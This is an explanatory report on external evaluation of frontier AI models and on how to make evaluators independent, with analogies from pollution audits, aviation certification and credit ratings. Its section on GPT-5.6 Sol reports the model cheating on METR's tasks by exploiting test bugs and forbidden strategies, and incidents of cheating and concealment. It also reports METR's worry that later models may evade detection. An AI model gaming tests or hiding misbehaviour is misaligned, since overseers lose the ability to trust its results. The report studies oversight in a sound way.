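In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. By early November, it had told prospective investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The public record doesn't show whether METR's findings prompted Anthropic's new wording.

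### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical". METR (2026) used its own method to test Sol, the most capable of these models. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

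Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
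| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, since the tasks can't measure this range reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, METR had put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of about 1 to 6 hours.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR's conclusion is weaker than OpenAI's claim that Sol was below High.

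METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed incidents of cheating and concealment during internal use and shared them, which suggested that it would notice worse ones. But METR warned that a later model with far fewer incidents might have learned to avoid detection. The lower number of flags for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, could have the same explanation. METR says testers need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better.

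*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not dispute the cheating and acknowledged some cheating in its system card. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Outside conclusions from inside data

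An outside assessment can rest largely on what the developer supplies. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's conclusion could be wrong too, so a regulator shouldn't count the company's report and METR's as independent evidence.

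Developers can also make an outside test sound more conclusive than it was. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that external testing had "produced findings consistent with" its view that the model fell short of the threshold for automated research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's wording may be accurate, but a hurried reader could think the testing had confirmed its view.

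Outsiders have tested Google DeepMind's models, but the company's own experts rated how harmful the answers were and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company gets new data this way but still judges for itself whether an answer was dangerous.

### The British institute's tests of safeguards

Some of the clearest evidence that outside testing changes a product comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which the company had said sufficiently reduced the risk, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its filters further. It also publicly credited the institute.

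By the end of 2025, the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some took its experts many hours. That contradicts any claim that a safeguard is unbreakable, but the safeguards might still stop most attackers, depending on how much time and skill attackers have.

UK AISI does not certify models as safe. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that the science was too young to do so. It described starting with quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report. Worrying or surprising results lead to deeper tests, which can take several more weeks. The weakness is that if a quick test misses a danger, nothing prompts a deeper one. The institute said it did not yet know how often this would happen.

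### Why exact reruns are difficult

To rerun a developer's test, an outsider needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says these are often hard to get. Some tests also depend on confidential techniques or on equipment that a company can't share securely. Outsiders therefore tend to rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

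Published descriptions of developers' tests rarely give outsiders enough detail to repeat them. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods in any detail, so other outsiders may be unable to repeat those evaluators' tests either.

A model may change between an outside test and an attempt to repeat it. OpenAI published new safety results for updates it made to GPT-5.6 in August, about two months after METR's report on Sol. METR's findings describe the June version, so someone who got a different score in September would not know whether the test or the model caused the difference. The public also cannot repeat a test while a model is withdrawn, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was for 19 days in June 2026.

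Open-weight models avoid both problems, since anyone can keep a copy and test it years later. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. The company that made the model took no part in three of them, all on open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. For closed models, outsiders often have too little time, access and information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

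Experts are also expensive. The British institute says specialists who probe a model by hand usually test each scenario only once. Studies comparing people working with and without AI are too slow and costly to cover every danger.

Even an affordable test can become too easy to be useful as models improve. Claude Mythos 5 was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of quickly setting an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). The model did too well for the tasks to show its limit, and repeating them would only confirm the score.

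### What companies did about serious findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for evidence that anyone had acted on outside tests. They covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

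The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own published frameworks recognise. The researchers therefore judged companies largely by hazards the companies have said they take seriously.

The researchers identified 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk they had set in advance. For 154 of these (86%), they found no "specific and proportionate" public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it. OpenAI's fixes after the British tests are the kind of action that could qualify.

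This is a strict definition, and a missing public record doesn't prove that a company did nothing. It may have fixed a weakness the next day and kept quiet to avoid alerting attackers. It may have announced better safeguards without saying who found the problem, or corrected the fault in its next model. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study appeared.

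Quiet fixes would have to be very common to remove the concern. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of the findings that met the criteria for significant risk. Even a documented response doesn't show that the fix worked unless someone tests the model again.

The study also can't count findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication and reveal only that a review took place. Developers may have acted on some of these findings and ignored others.

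The Belfer researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways others can attribute and verify. That is already a problem for regulators, because they can't tell whether a fault was fixed or neglected. The EU's AI Office could use its power to request information and ask each developer, in confidence, what it did about each serious finding.

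Governments did not act much more often. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had influenced policy, and only one case involved binding action. By comparison, a failed US government crash test usually leads to a recall. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, then recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes.

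### Who should have to prove what

Some critics think outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Outside testers look for signs that a particular model is dangerous, and the developer carries on unless they find some. But the testers have little time and admit that they cannot show a model to be safe. The critics argue that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue, because many leading researchers warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They add that when testers have no power to stop a release, their work gives companies undeserved credibility and draws effort away from campaigning for laws.

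Evaluators and their defenders reply that Europe and several American states now have laws on frontier AI, and that legislators can more easily require testing if competent testers already exist. METR describes its evaluation of Sol as a way to develop the practical methods of outside testing before formal oversight is in place. The British institute argues that its tests let governments check companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and prepare officials for new risks.

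The Belfer figures support the critics' complaint that findings have few consequences. But outside review doesn't have to put the burden of proof on the public. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it asked whether the company had established its conclusion and decided that it had not. That decision had no effect on the model, because no law made the model's release depend on the quality of Anthropic's argument.

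Since 1962, the United States has required drug companies to prove that their products work, which they can do with randomised trials. AI developers have no comparable way to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that placed a strict burden of proof on them would for now amount to a halt in development. Many of the critics would welcome a halt. The rest would have to decide how much evidence short of proof is enough.

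## Who should choose and pay the checker?

Checkers report bad news more reliably when the company they examine can't choose, pay or dismiss them, and when someone else sometimes repeats their work. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors who worked under new rules on hiring, pay and supervision were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit.

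### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. These safeguards achieved little. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

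Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and they randomly moved about half of them to a system with four new features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
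- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The best half got 50% more per audit than the worst quarter.

Engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false reports of compliance, compared with about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better auditors.

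Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, including losing their electricity. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

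The experiment can't show which of the four features mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also think the features depend on one another. Repeat visits, for example, would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win their next client.

In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed fee. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI, a legal information site. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

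### What AI regulators could copy

A central pool would be the easiest feature to copy. A few large developers could pay fees to a regulator, which would then pay the evaluators. The fees would have to cover the full cost of a serious examination, or evaluators would have the same reason to skimp that Gujarat's auditors had.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than for the plant audits. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI model in depth, and some of them specialise in a single risk. If only two can assess how much a model could help someone make biological weapons, choosing between them at random changes little. An evaluator also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial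 auditing, and the same would make sense for AI. Where random assignment isn't sensible, a regulator could still choose the evaluator for a fixed term.

Repeat checks could work for some AI tests. If an auditor falsifies results at ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be revisited. A government institute could similarly rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or give the evaluator a model with a known fault to see whether the evaluator reports it. But there is no agreed instrument for measuring the risk that a model will deceive its developer, whereas Gujarat's engineers could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment.

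Paying for accuracy has the same limitation. A regulator could reward evaluators whose scores others can reproduce, but it can't easily reward a correct judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely. If it paid evaluators for agreeing with whoever repeats their checks, both parties might settle on the conventional answer.

Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst offenders. AI evaluators' findings have had few such consequences, so changing who pays the evaluators would probably make their reports more honest without making the models much safer.

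### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Some regulators let the maker's own staff do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner design, but it authorises companies such as Boeing to select employees who approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and save the FAA much work. But Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

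Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. As a result, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Extra training would have been expensive for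 Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this but did not tell the agency.

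A law passed in December 2020 kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a company selects to act on the agency's behalf. It must also give these employees an FAA adviser, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The agency can't delegate decisions on novel, safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

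The people who act for the regulator at Boeing are still Boeing employees. In 2024 an expert panel set up by law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against them but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. Safety staff at AI developers are in a similar position, except that they generally don't act for a regulator.

### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

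Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so researchers could compare ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors.

In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The rise occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from leniency. A general improvement in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern, though the study is weaker evidence than a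 randomised experiment because S&P chose when to switch. Duflo and colleagues cite a separate comparison, in which the gap between the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one was larger when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never introduced the system. European carmakers also still choose and pay the technical services that test their vehicles.

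### Four designs for AI

The main proposals for AI differ in who would have power over the checker.

| Design | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who is liable for a wrong pass | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Probably the developer; the government can also revoke the licence | The verifier, but only for wilful misconduct | Developers can seek out a lenient verifier |
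| Government examination | The government | The government at first, later developers through a public fund | The government | The developer, and private verifiers once the system relies on them | Too few expert officials, and political pressure |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body | Developers, through fees | Whoever controls its board | Probably not the body | The industry may write rules that suit it |
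| Mandatory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer | The developer, through premiums | The developer, if another insurer will cover it | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The worst disasters would exceed any policy |

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers. Supporters expect competing IVOs to develop better standards than legislators could, and to keep those standards current.

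The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bill in July. It has not become law, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that few people expected quick action from Washington.

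The IVO would examine the developer's safety framework, its monitoring and how it deals with the risks it finds, including those from models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unwelcome one. The IVO would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could suspend work on the model.

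The rules on the IVO's own incentives are weaker. Developers would choose their IVO, and the bill's section on IVOs has no rule on who pays them and doesn't prevent a developer from replacing one after a critical report. The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules, which could fill these gaps. Each IVO would also propose its own tests and methods for the department's approval, so a developer could choose the licensed IVO whose methods are most likely to favour its models.

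An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It could still lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Losing it would be a serious penalty for an IVO with many clients, but a careless IVO could keep its earnings until something went wrong.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies letting developers choose their own checkers as the main flaw in current IVO proposals. The evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there competed for the plants' business, which drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Competition would improve IVOs' standards only if the buyer wanted a rigorous examination.

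States are moving faster than Congress. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help developers in court but not fully protect them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating IVOs, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits that state law requires, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own audit rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

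### Government examiners first

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says no healthy market for IVOs exists yet, so government staff would carry out every examination at first. Private verifiers could join later, one risk area at a time, after an official certified that enough capable ones existed. In the second phase, the developer would choose a verifier to work alongside the government's examiners. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The regulator could then compare their reports to see whether the one the developer chose was consistently more lenient.

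ARI would let private verifiers help check that a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would do both.

Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and verifiers would rotate. A cap would limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. The cap couldn't be very strict in such a small market, because a verifier that worked only for five developers would get at least 20% of its income from one of them. Verifiers would also lose any protection from lawsuits once the system relied mainly on their examinations.

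Using government examiners does the most to separate the checker from the developer, but the government must be able to recruit enough experts. The FAA delegates work to Boeing partly because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. ARI expects the volume of work to be a bigger problem than competence. Examiners could also face political pressure to favour or punish a company, which is one reason to publish the standards they apply and let courts review their orders.

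### An industry-funded body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Curi reports that the White House also favours letting the industry police itself. An official told her that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want".

American stockbrokers already have an industry-funded regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes and enforces rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Courts generally protect it from lawsuits over its regulatory decisions. A similar body for AI could offer higher salaries than a government agency and draw on the companies' expertise. But if every leading developer must agree to its rules, the most reluctant one can keep the standard low for all. Leading developers could also write rules that hinder smaller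 rivals.

An industry can fund its checker without controlling it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, gets most of its income from a levy on those companies, but the SEC appoints its members. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported weaknesses in its financial controls. The clients still chose and paid their auditors, which suggests that inspecting the checker helps even without changing who hires it.

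### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have to pay claims from their own capital, so they would have a reason to inspect developers, demand safeguards and charge more for risky models. A developer could look for a cheaper insurer, but that insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

Insurers have less incentive to reduce the risk of the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but if the policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer's share is only $5 million. Tests that halved the risk would save society $50 million and the insurer $2.5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on them. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base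 their prices.

A shared fund could raise the limit. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and then share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. If AI developers shared losses this way, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. This would work best for harms that are large but still payable, such as a cyberattack on a bank.

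### Evaluators' funders and personal ties

Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money need other funding, and philanthropists are one of their main sources. Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and often treats preventing AI catastrophe as a priority. Critics fear that evaluators funded by these donors will exaggerate the danger.

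In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht objects that some of the donors who fund evaluators also fund groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so the lobbyists are in effect promoting work for their sister organisations. He recognises that this money sustained the field and paid for tests that companies had little commercial reason to buy. But he thinks the overlap gives opponents an easy political target, and he suggests that government institutes or civil society groups commission tests from commercial evaluators. If developers commissioned the tests, the evaluators would have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies.

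Other critics think evaluators are too close to the companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the developers are well suited to testing their models.

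These replies are reasonable, but they don't address evaluators' fear of losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new audit laws, says evaluators have told her they must "be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)).

There is little evidence so far for the charge of alarmism, since METR has repeatedly agreed with developers that the risk from their current models is low. But METR could be agreeing because it is close to the companies, and the published reports aren't enough to rule that out.

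The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, while ARI would restrict staff from moving between examiners and developers. Banning anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A regulator could instead bar evaluators from assessing companies where they have recent or family ties, and have a checker with different funders repeat some of their tests.
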